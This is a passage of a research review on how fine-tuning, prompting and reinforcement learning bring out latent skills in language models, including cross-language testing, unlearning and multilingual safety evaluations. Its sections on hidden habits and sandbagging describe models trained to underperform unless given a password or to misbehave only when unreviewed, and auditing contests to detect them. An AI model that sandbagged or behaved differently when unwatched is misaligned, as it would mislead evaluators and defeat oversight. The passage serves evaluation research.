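EDL depends on how researchers train the model. If they set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) much too low, even a latent skill will appear slowly. The loss might then fall evenly over the 100 labels, and the EDL would come out at 90 bits instead of 1.8. Developers also usually train on batches of several examples, which can raise EDL because the model has to predict the whole batch before it learns from any of it. With batches of ten, the lowest possible EDL in the same case is 18 bits, even if a single label would have been enough to bring out the skill. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the training method the same when comparing models, but a method that suits one model may suit another badly, so it would be fairer to search for the best settings for each.

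Measurements with few examples are also noisy. If the losses on individual labels typically differ from their average by half a bit, the sum of 100 losses will vary by about 5 bits from one sample to the next (0.5 × √100), which is more than the 1.8 bits the researcher hopes to detect. The formula also multiplies any error in the test loss by *n*, so if the estimate is off by 0.02 bits, the EDL for 100 labels is off by 2 bits. Researchers can reduce both errors by repeating the training with different examples and by using a large test set.

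EDL measures how much a model's predictions improved, not what the model learned. In a badly designed inference test, for example, the answer might be "no" whenever the second sentence contains a negation. A model could learn this shortcut from a handful of examples, and the low EDL would look like a sign of latent reasoning. Test questions from a different source would help expose the mistake.

Some skills are also so simple that teaching them takes few bits. If an invented country has one of four cities as its capital, a model can learn which one from a 2-bit label, even though it couldn't have known the answer before. Learning a skill from few bits is therefore evidence that the skill was latent only if learning it from scratch would take many more. For multiplication, the researchers could measure how many bits that takes by using a model that hadn't learned it. For most skills that evaluators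 care about, nobody knows how much information a model without the skill would need.

Training can also damage a model while it brings out a skill. David and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on mathematics problems with correct final answers but worked solutions taken from other problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the adapter produced by this training, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before the training. The adapter must have contained something useful that the damage had hidden. A drop in performance after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

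### Habits can look like missing skills

A model may need a lot of training to do something it is already able to do, because it normally does something else. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied habits of this kind. They trained five models to misbehave only if the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, failed to point out flaws in a user's reasoning in that case. Five control models always behaved well. Ten kinds of trick prompt couldn't distinguish the two groups.

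The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, but let only a small fraction of the parameters change. When 5% of the parameters could change, every model with the hidden habit showed it more strongly than its control did. The models learned nothing if too few parameters could change, and the difference between the two groups disappeared if too many could. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method gives a wrong result, and it requires examples of the behaviour being looked for.

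Gemma 3 tends to express distress in long conversations. In one of their comparisons, it learned to do so readily when 5% of an adapter's parameters were trainable, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can presumably write Greek already, so the training mostly had to overcome its habit of answering in the language of the question. Researchers who count parameters or bits while a model learns to answer in Amharic may therefore measure the same kind of habit and mistake it for a missing skill.

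It would therefore be useful to test these methods on models whose skills are known. Greenblatt and colleagues made models that hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models that could also be used. In its controlled experiments, fine-tuning changed a model's earlier capabilities only slightly, and further training could "revive" one that seemed to have gone. In both cases, a good measure should show that restoring the skill takes few bits.

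### What a test in another language would look like

EDL doesn't seem to have been applied to training in a new target language, which isn't among the kinds of task that *Bits That Count* lists. The closest related measure is in Tsvetkov and Kipnis's *Information Parity*. They compare how efficiently a model compresses text in one language and in a reference language, and use the result to predict what the model can do in each. But they measure the model as it is, so their method can't show what a few examples would add.

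The second step of the argument about capability tests was that a few examples carry too little information to have taught the skill. Researchers could adapt the multiplication experiment to test this across languages. They would make up a rule for sorting sentences into two groups, one that no pretraining text could have contained, and teach it in English to one copy of a multilingual model. They would train a second copy on the same English sentences with shuffled labels, so that it couldn't learn the rule. Then they would train both copies on Amharic examples of the rule and compare how many bits each needed to reach the same loss on new Amharic questions.

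If the first copy needed 5 bits and the second needed 500, a few Amharic examples couldn't have taught the rule, so most of it must have transferred from English. If both needed 500 bits, nothing useful had transferred. Because the rule is invented, the model is unlikely to have learned it from Amharic text beforehand.

Both copies should answer with the same two symbols in English and Amharic, so that neither has to learn new answer words. The researchers should sum the loss over each answer instead of averaging it over tokens, because the same answer can take more tokens in one language than in another. They should also use several dataset sizes, from a single example to perhaps a thousand, and draw many random samples of the smallest size.

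Bob has all the questions from the start, so EDL counts only the labels and misses any Amharic that a model learns from the questions. To reduce this problem, the researchers could first train both copies on all the Amharic questions as plain text, without labels. They could also repeat the experiment with only 100 trainable parameters during the labelled training. Those parameters could hold at most 1,600 bits, including anything the model learned from the questions at that stage.

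For a real skill such as natural language inference, researchers have no copy of the model that lacks only that skill. They would have to compare the model with a different one that fails at inference even in English but handles Amharic equally well. Tsvetkov and Kipnis's measure could help them choose one. The evidence would be weaker than for an invented rule, because the two models would also differ in other ways.

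A model might need most of the bits in a high Amharic EDL to learn the words, so a high EDL wouldn't show that it can't reason. Researchers could check this by measuring EDL on an English translation of the same examples. If the model needed few bits in English and many in Amharic, it would mostly have been learning the language.

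## What do tests given in one language miss?

Asking a model the same questions in another language is an easier way to look for a latent skill than measuring how many bits the model absorbs, which takes repeated training runs and access to its weights. But some differences in scores between languages come from bad translations or faulty scoring programs, even though the model has the skill in both languages.

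### Skills and facts that turn up in another language

For most current models, the average difference in accuracy between languages is modest. The 20 models that Bajpai and colleagues tested were often slightly less accurate in the target languages than in the source language.

Some smaller models still have large gaps between languages, even on school mathematics. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on a corrected version of the MGSM problems. It solved 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. A test given only in Swahili would have missed its ability to solve at least 46 of the 250 problems.

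An English test can miss facts that a model can recall in another language. Models generally answer ECLeKTic questions better in the language of the original Wikipedia article, which for some questions is Korean or Hebrew.

Averages can also hide questions that a model answers reliably in one language and hardly ever in another. MBZUAI's *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* (2025) describes how researchers at the university looked for such questions. They had GPT-4o translate English questions into 16 languages, then searched automatically for small changes that kept the meaning but made the translated version harder. The search produced about 6,000 pairs of questions, which the team gave to ten models from 2024. The models got nearly all the English versions right, but their average accuracy fell by more than 50% in the other languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best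 overall, but its accuracy dropped by 44.1% in Amharic and 51.5% in Yoruba. In Chinese, which has plenty of training text, the average drop was nearly 60%.

The researchers searched for questions that would produce these gaps, so the gaps aren't typical. But the search cost only about $0.05 per question (considerably more in French, German and Spanish), so such questions can't be very rare. GPT-4o may also have translated some of them badly, which would look just like a failure by the model being tested.

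### Facts that survive removal

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous information. Researchers can study it by training a model on invented facts and then trying to remove them.

Removing facts from a model in English often leaves them available in other languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier attempts showed limited transfer and inconsistent forgetting. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) also reports that in earlier work, unlearning with English data was largely ineffective in other languages. It adds that after English-only unlearning, a model may start to answer in the wrong language. A scoring program that checks for a Korean answer could then record a fact as forgotten when the model has given it in English.

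The largest study, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), covers 174 combinations of language and script. The researchers used questions about invented authors, among other material. They fine-tuned 81 models from three families on these facts, each in one of 27 languages. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model, always in the language in which it had learned the facts.

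For comparison, they trained a matching model that never saw the facts to be removed. If *p* is the probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, then

removal = 1 − [*p*(after unlearning) − *p*(never taught)] / [*p*(before unlearning) − *p*(never taught)]

Suppose the probability is 0.9 before unlearning, 0.3 afterwards, and 0.1 in the model that never saw the fact. Removal is then 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Skow and colleagues stopped the unlearning once removal in the training language reached about 95%, to compare the methods fairly. An evaluator who checked only that language would have concluded that unlearning had removed nearly everything.

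| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, question and answer in the training language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal, question in another language, answer in the training language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal, question and answer both in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

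These are averages over all the training languages, so they don't show how English alone would compare. GradDiff's 110.5%, which looks like the best result, means that the models gave correct answers a lower probability than models that had never seen the facts. That is more than forgetting, and may be partly due to general damage to the models' abilities in those languages.

The percentages also don't show how much there was to remove. Learning the facts had raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in the training language, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and just 0.09 when the answer was in another language too. So a large percentage of access left in some language may correspond to only a small rise in probability. These figures also suggest the language of the answer matters more than the language of the question. An evaluator looking for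 leftover knowledge should therefore let the model answer in the language in which it learned the facts.

A fact that a model seems to have unlearned can reappear when the question is written in a different script. Skow and colleagues trained a model to unlearn a fact about an author's genre, using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Devanagari script. The expected answer was the same in both cases. Wording also made a difference within English, where two versions of one question still gave probabilities of 0.827 and 0.621 after unlearning. The training seems to have suppressed particular ways of reaching the fact but left the fact itself in the weights.

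Someone checking whether knowledge has been removed from a model should vary the language, script and wording of the tests, and compare the results with those of a model that never had the knowledge. Testing a few widely spoken languages doesn't guarantee that the removal worked in the rest. Most of the languages where removal worked worst have little training text, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult.

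Unlearning in every language did more damage to the models' knowledge of other facts and to their writing. Skow and colleagues instead choose a few languages in which the models' representation of a sentence is close to their representations of its translations in many other languages. Compared with uniform selection, this reduced how accessible the unlearned facts remained in the other languages by 7.8–27.3% on average. The languages that worked best individually did not reliably make the best set.

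### Gaps that come from the test

MGSM is one of the most common tests of reasoning in several languages. Professionals translated the problems, and each answer is a number, so scoring should be easy. When Peter and colleagues at Google gave it to 11 recent models, almost all of them did badly in French. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili but only 80.0% in French, even though French has far more training text than Swahili.

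The program that picked out the answers was part of the explanation. It used a widely shared script that deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point, so when a model wrote two thousand in a common European style, as 2.000, the program read it as 2. It also did not convert Bengali numerals, which Google's Gemma 3 models often used.

The translations had errors too. One English problem says that "every second glass" costs 60% of the normal price of $5, but the German version gives the discount on each additional glass. Ten glasses would cost $40 in English and $32 in German, so a model that understood the German correctly would lose the point. In another problem, an orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English but five *times* less in German.

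Peter and colleagues replaced the program and corrected the questions, without changing anything about the models:

| Model and language | Original test | New answer extraction | Corrected questions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 98.4% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
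| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, English | 97.6% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 81.2% |

GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, a difference of three questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores in any two languages now differed by at most 2 points, and English wasn't the best language for any of them. Weaker models kept some of their gaps, such as GPT-OSS-20B's in Swahili.

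The method of correction may have made the gaps look a little too small. Peter and colleagues looked for errors by finding translated questions that most strong models got wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these questions again and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the English original. This could have replaced a correct but difficult Telugu sentence with an easier one. But it can't be the main reason the French gap shrank, because the new extraction program alone recovered 10 of GPT-5's points there.

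The correction also affects how to read older MGSM results. Across the 11 models, it raised French scores by 7.6 to 18.4 points and Swahili scores by 3.2 to 7.2. In the tests by Yong and colleagues, the original Qwen 2.5 model scored 14 points lower in French than in English and 42 points lower in Swahili. If their test had similar faults, these might explain most of the French gap, but the Swahili gap is much too large for them to explain fully.

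Faults in a test can also make a model look better than it is. One German question in MGSM had Thursday where the English had Tuesday, which strictly speaking made it unsolvable. Most models inferred the intended question and gave the expected answer. That takes some intelligence, but it isn't evidence that they understood the German as written.

High zero-shot scores can have similar causes. A shortcut such as answering "no" to any inference question that contains a negation can transfer from English examples to Swahili translations, making it look as if reasoning had transferred. Wrong answer options that are easy to eliminate have the same effect, as Oji and colleagues found with their Persian factual questions. A translator who leaves names in Latin letters may also give the model a link it would lack if the names were spelled locally.

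Models may also have seen the test during training. Peter and colleagues consider this likely for MGSM, and point out that it would widen the gap between English scores and those in other languages if the English version were more common in the training data than the translations. A model that had memorized the translations too could score equally well in every language without any transfer.

### What the AI institutes learned from testing together

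National AI institutes have run into many of these problems in joint tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began with a pilot that included academic questions in 14 languages. In 2025 its members ran two larger exercises, mainly on whether models behave safely and how to measure that. Safety behaviour, like skills and facts, can fail to transfer from one language to another.

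*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first of these, which Singapore led. It covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from existing English tests, using people and software, and had native speakers check the translations. They gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and human annotators then judged the answers too.

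Human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, within about 10–15%, but on privacy questions both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Each result comes from a single run on older models, and the institutes call their findings indicative.

The human and automated judges disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful content, and the automated judge accepted it because of the warning. An evaluator who relied on that judge would have thought the models safer than they were, by an amount that depended on the language.

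A model can also seem safe because it writes nonsense. Asked in Telugu about a person's family, one model produced an almost incomprehensible text about a film star and switched partway into English. Such an answer isn't dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model would behave safely if its Telugu were better. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases that didn't fit their categories.

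Even a good translation may change what a question means. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, then judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to describe wrongdoing no longer did. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to the culture instead of translating them literally. They also recommend testing the automated judge with different instructions and languages, and repeating each run.

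The next exercise tested AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Each agent got 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools. One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only because of the first agent. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

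Translation was harder than in the earlier exercise because the institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks. If they translated a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked the person up, the agent could fail because the names no longer matched. In some of the harmless tasks, such a failure counted against the agent just as unsafe behaviour did. Agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks even in English, so the pass rates measure a mixture of safety, skill and the quality of the tools.

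Automated judges also did worse with agents than with conversations. The better of the two judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the annotators. An evaluator therefore can't correct the judges' scores by subtracting the same amount in every language.

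After a meeting in 2025, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network's later guide to automated testing, *Best Practice* (2026), lists settings that evaluators can adjust to bring out a model's abilities, such as the prompt and the amount of reasoning, but the language of the test isn't among them.

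### The language of dangerous-capability tests

Developers report some of their tests in system cards or model cards, which they publish with new models. These cards now often include results in several languages, but mostly for general knowledge or safety behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a test that uses harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. That test measures whether the model is willing to help with a crime, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures how much help the model could give.

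Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 System Card* was the company's first to measure the gap in accuracy between English and languages with little training text. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports multilingual results, from two tests called GMMLU and MILU, but it puts them under general capabilities, separate from the tests on chemical and biological weapons and on hacking. A good multilingual score doesn't show what the model would do on those dangerous tasks in another language.

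Public evidence of dangerous-capability tests in languages other than English is hard to find. An English test of a leading model is more likely to miss knowledge than reasoning. For example, if a model was trained on the manual for an industrial control system only in Japanese, an evaluator may need to ask about it in Japanese.

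## Do a few examples also reveal hidden skills outside language?

Outside language, an evaluator usually has no second score, like the English one, to show what a model can do. Some researchers get around this by deliberately hiding a skill in a model. They know how well the model performs when the skill is available, so they can measure how much of that performance a given method recovers.

### Skills hidden behind a password

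Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out the hidden skill without the password. The models in their main experiments had about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were writing short programs, solving competition math problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

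On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives a model more information and is harder to memorize than a single letter. The difference in the amount of training data may be quite small when measured in bits, the unit of excess description length. Three hundred answers with four options each contain at most 600 bits, about as many as one 400-token program at an average loss of 1.5 bits per token.

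Models trained on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered their performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. On the multiple-choice test, how far the recovery spread varied by subject. But demonstrations from an area in which the model had never underperformed did little to restore performance in the others. An evaluator who can write demonstrations only for harmless tasks therefore can't count on them to reveal a skill that the model hides only on dangerous ones.

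Recovery was incomplete in three situations, including explaining faulty code, where the models improved but remained well short of their performance with the password. They had learned this skill partly through reinforcement learning, which had made them better at it than a model that only imitates the reference explanations. Recovery was nearly complete on every task when Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from the model as it was before they hid the skill. A real evaluator wouldn't have such demonstrations, because producing them requires the hidden skill.

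Weak demonstrations were also not enough, however many there were. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older model, became more accurate than Llama 7B but less accurate than they were with the password. This could be a problem when testing the strongest models, if nobody can write demonstrations as good as the models' best work. Greenblatt and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

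The researchers used reinforcement learning without demonstrations, which needs only right-or-wrong marks. It recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining faulty code, but only when the model's visible answers were good enough to begin with. It worked less well in mathematics, where the visible answers were very poor. A model that produced random tokens didn't recover, because it had no successes to reinforce.

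### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on models with password-protected skills and on a second kind of model they designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the full skill in both kinds, while activation steering failed. In programming, only fine-tuning could unlock the harder kind. Combining methods seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

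Prompting was no longer successful when people actively tried to defeat it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password. The other team had to find those two without knowing how the first team had made them.

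The auditors tried prompts with worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including Bible verses. One of the two underperforming models, Cedar, gained less from these prompts than some ordinary models. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right.

Training was much better at restoring performance than at finding the culprits. For each test, the auditors fine-tuned a model on one correct answer written by a Claude model. Taylor and colleagues report that this fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, though they tested the second one, Oak, on its hidden skill only after the contest. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak on just one, a set of hacking puzzles. These are some of the gains from a single demonstration:

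| Model | Test | Task in the demonstration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, underperforms on many tests | Hacking puzzles | Science question | 17 points |
| Oak, underperforms only on hacking | Hacking puzzles | Hacking puzzle | 35 points |
| Oak | Hacking puzzles | General reasoning | None |
| Baobab, hides nothing | Science questions | Science question | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model | General reasoning | General reasoning | 10 points |
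| Llama 3.1 8B | General reasoning | Programming | 10 points |

Training on another task helped Cedar but not Oak. This fits what Greenblatt and colleagues found, since Oak was not underperforming on the other tasks, so training on them had nothing to correct. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a model underperforms broadly or selectively, so only demonstrations of the tested task are reasonably safe to rely on.

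Baobab and Llama 3.1 8B had no hidden skills, yet each gained 10 points. The gain led the auditors to wrongly suspect Baobab of having hidden skills. It also shows that ordinary models may perform below their ability in a standard test, or at least that a single demonstration can raise their scores. The auditors kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which favours lucky results, so the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

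A gain after a demonstration doesn't always mean the model already had the skill. Oak gained 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from the password, so the demonstration did more than reveal a hidden skill. In noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to 100%, whether or not they had been underperforming. Their opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration taught them moves they could repeat to win every game.

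### A thousand examples of reasoning

Developers have used small training sets to bring out reasoning skills that no one had deliberately hidden. The best-known case is s1, the Qwen 2.5 models that reasoned in English about Swahili problems after training on 1,000 long worked solutions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *s1* that this training raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. On science questions written for people with doctorates, its score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

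The researchers picked the 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000, and training on the whole pool added little. The worked solutions came from a Google Gemini model, and an automated grader judged only 53.6% of them correct. Since nearly half the answers were wrong, the trained model can't have gained much from copying them. It probably learned to work through problems at length and check its steps.

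In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on even fewer examples, 817 problems selected from tens of millions, and it scored 57.1% on AIME problems. They compare this with 6.5% for earlier models trained on about a hundred times as many examples. But the 6.5% isn't the score of the model they started from, so the 50-point difference doesn't measure how much the 817 examples added.

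Ye and colleagues argue that how many examples are needed to bring out complex reasoning depends on how much relevant knowledge the model acquired in pretraining and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge. On this view, the difficulty of the task matters much less. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly argues from the s1 result that the ability to reason is latent in pretrained models.

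The small number of examples is weaker evidence of hidden skills than it looks, because each example is long and a stronger model wrote the ones used for s1. Some of that model's methods may have been new to Qwen. A model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 such solutions reached 72.6% on the same AIME problems, so training could improve results beyond what a thousand examples achieved.

### Reinforcement learning on a single example

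Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because no teacher writes the solutions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) describes a 2025 study led by Wang in which training on one example recovered most of the gain from a full dataset. A small, carefully chosen set of examples can also replace a larger one. In *LIMR* (2025), training on 1,389 selected problems worked at least as well as training on all 8,523.

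A single problem gives the model very little information about mathematics. The model may make thousands of attempts, but they are all marked against the same answer, so the marks together contain no more information than that answer does. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME, that is about 10 bits. The text of the problem adds some more, but far less than a course in algebra would. The model must therefore have already had most of what it needed to solve *other* problems.

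Reinforcement learning on thousands of problems may work differently, because more problems provide more feedback and a model could build on its own discoveries during long training. Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether this happens in practice.

### The repeated-sampling test

The argument centres on a test called pass@*k*. Researchers let a model attempt each problem *k* times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

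pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. It scores 2% with one attempt per problem, but about 92% with 128 attempts if one success is enough. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, it solves half of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the others. Its score rises to 40% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 128. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

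Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their starting models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. The starting models got no worked examples in the prompt and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so the comparison didn't favour them.

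With enough attempts, a model can also guess the right answer by luck. AIME problems have 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would solve about 23% of them in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that models had solved least often. Among these, the starting model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 easy school problems and five of six AIME problems. The results in programming showed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

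They conclude that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely but adds no new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its starting model at every *k*. If that is generally true, some of the gains in s1 and LIMO may come from teaching the model new skills, and reinforcement learning provides cleaner evidence of latent reasoning.

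### Evidence that training makes existing answers more likely

Later studies of published models have mostly supported Yue and colleagues. Yang compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models, which already wrote long solutions, and divided each gain into three parts. The first came from finishing answers before the token limit, the second from being right more often once finished, and the third from solving problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, the third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four test sets.

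Closer checks ruled out most of the apparently new solutions. In one batch of 121 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 no longer counted when Yang generated the answers again, and in nine the answers differed only in form, which left three. When the token limit was tight, most of the change in scores came from models finishing more or fewer answers within it, and a longer limit let the starting models close most of that gap.

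*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. The model failed 29 school problems before training and solved them afterwards, but the untrained version solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught it to format its answers consistently, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the gain from RL in individual tokens. They had a small Qwen model attempt 120 AIME problems, but used its RL-trained version's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

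That result doesn't show that the untrained model had the skill, because the borrowed tokens may have contained the important decisions. The same objection applies to copying activations from English into Italian. Another test provides much stronger evidence. The researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and gave no other help. Accuracy rose to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it must have prompted the model to use a method it already had. The later tokens mattered more, however. When the researchers used the untrained model's own preferred token at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

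The way reinforcement learning works helps to explain these findings. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt *i* gets a score relative to the others:

score of attempt *i* = (mark *i* − average mark) / (spread of the marks + a tiny constant)

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the marks and scores are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in a round of eight. Training therefore tends to strengthen what the model can already do fairly often.

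Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this explanation to design a remedy. They looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before continuing with reinforcement learning. Three such rounds raised the models' average pass@256 score by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

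This makes the number of examples an even poorer guide to whether training revealed or taught a skill. Either pass@256 marks the limit of what the model could do before training, and about sixty worked solutions helped teach it something new, or the solutions only revealed a skill that did not appear in 256 attempts.

### Evidence that training can add skills

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites two earlier replies to Yue and colleagues. ProRL reported that prolonged reinforcement learning made some previously unreachable problems solvable, and a team led by Yuan found that models could learn to combine simple operations. In both cases, critics could object that the pretraining data might already have contained the supposedly new skill.

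To rule this out, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained their own small model on puzzles that involve replacing strings of letters according to fixed rules. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. The pretraining text contained only single steps. Solving the hard test problems one step at a time would have exceeded the limit of 256 tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" at once.

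Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. After training, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first improved at the single steps, and only later combined them into shortcuts and reused them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, this time training it to simplify logical circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve step by step, and every success used a valid shortcut. The version it was trained from rarely solved such problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one kind of shortcut correctly in seven of nine cases, although no one had demonstrated it and no training problem had required it.

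This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create a new ability, but the token limit matters a great deal. The starting model already knew the individual steps and might have solved many of the hard problems with more tokens. Abdulsalam and colleagues treat the ability to solve them within the limit as new. If the starting model had run out of tokens, Yang would attribute a similar gain to finishing within the limit. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

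What a model learned earlier also matters. In the letter puzzles, shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pretraining text had shown several reductions in a row. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards did not pick up the other strategy through reinforcement learning, but a model that had learned both worked out when to use each. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished models and found gains both with one attempt and with 32, but the effect depended on the earlier stages of training. Thirty-two attempts are also too few to rule out rare successes.

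Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that the usual kind of reinforcement learning mostly makes a capable model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve. Such training can also add new procedures if the model has their parts and trains long enough to combine them. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts has some of what it needs, but it doesn't *exhibit* the skill in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, which requires good answers across a representative set of inputs. Some of the remaining disagreement is about words, since training that turns such rare successes into a dependable skill can reasonably be called either elicitation or teaching.

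### Are artificially hidden skills easier to recover?

One objection to the password experiments is that the researchers gave the models a complete skill and a simple rule for when not to use it. A single example may be enough to undo that rule, but a skill that nobody deliberately hid may be incomplete, or connected to the wrong cues in many different ways.

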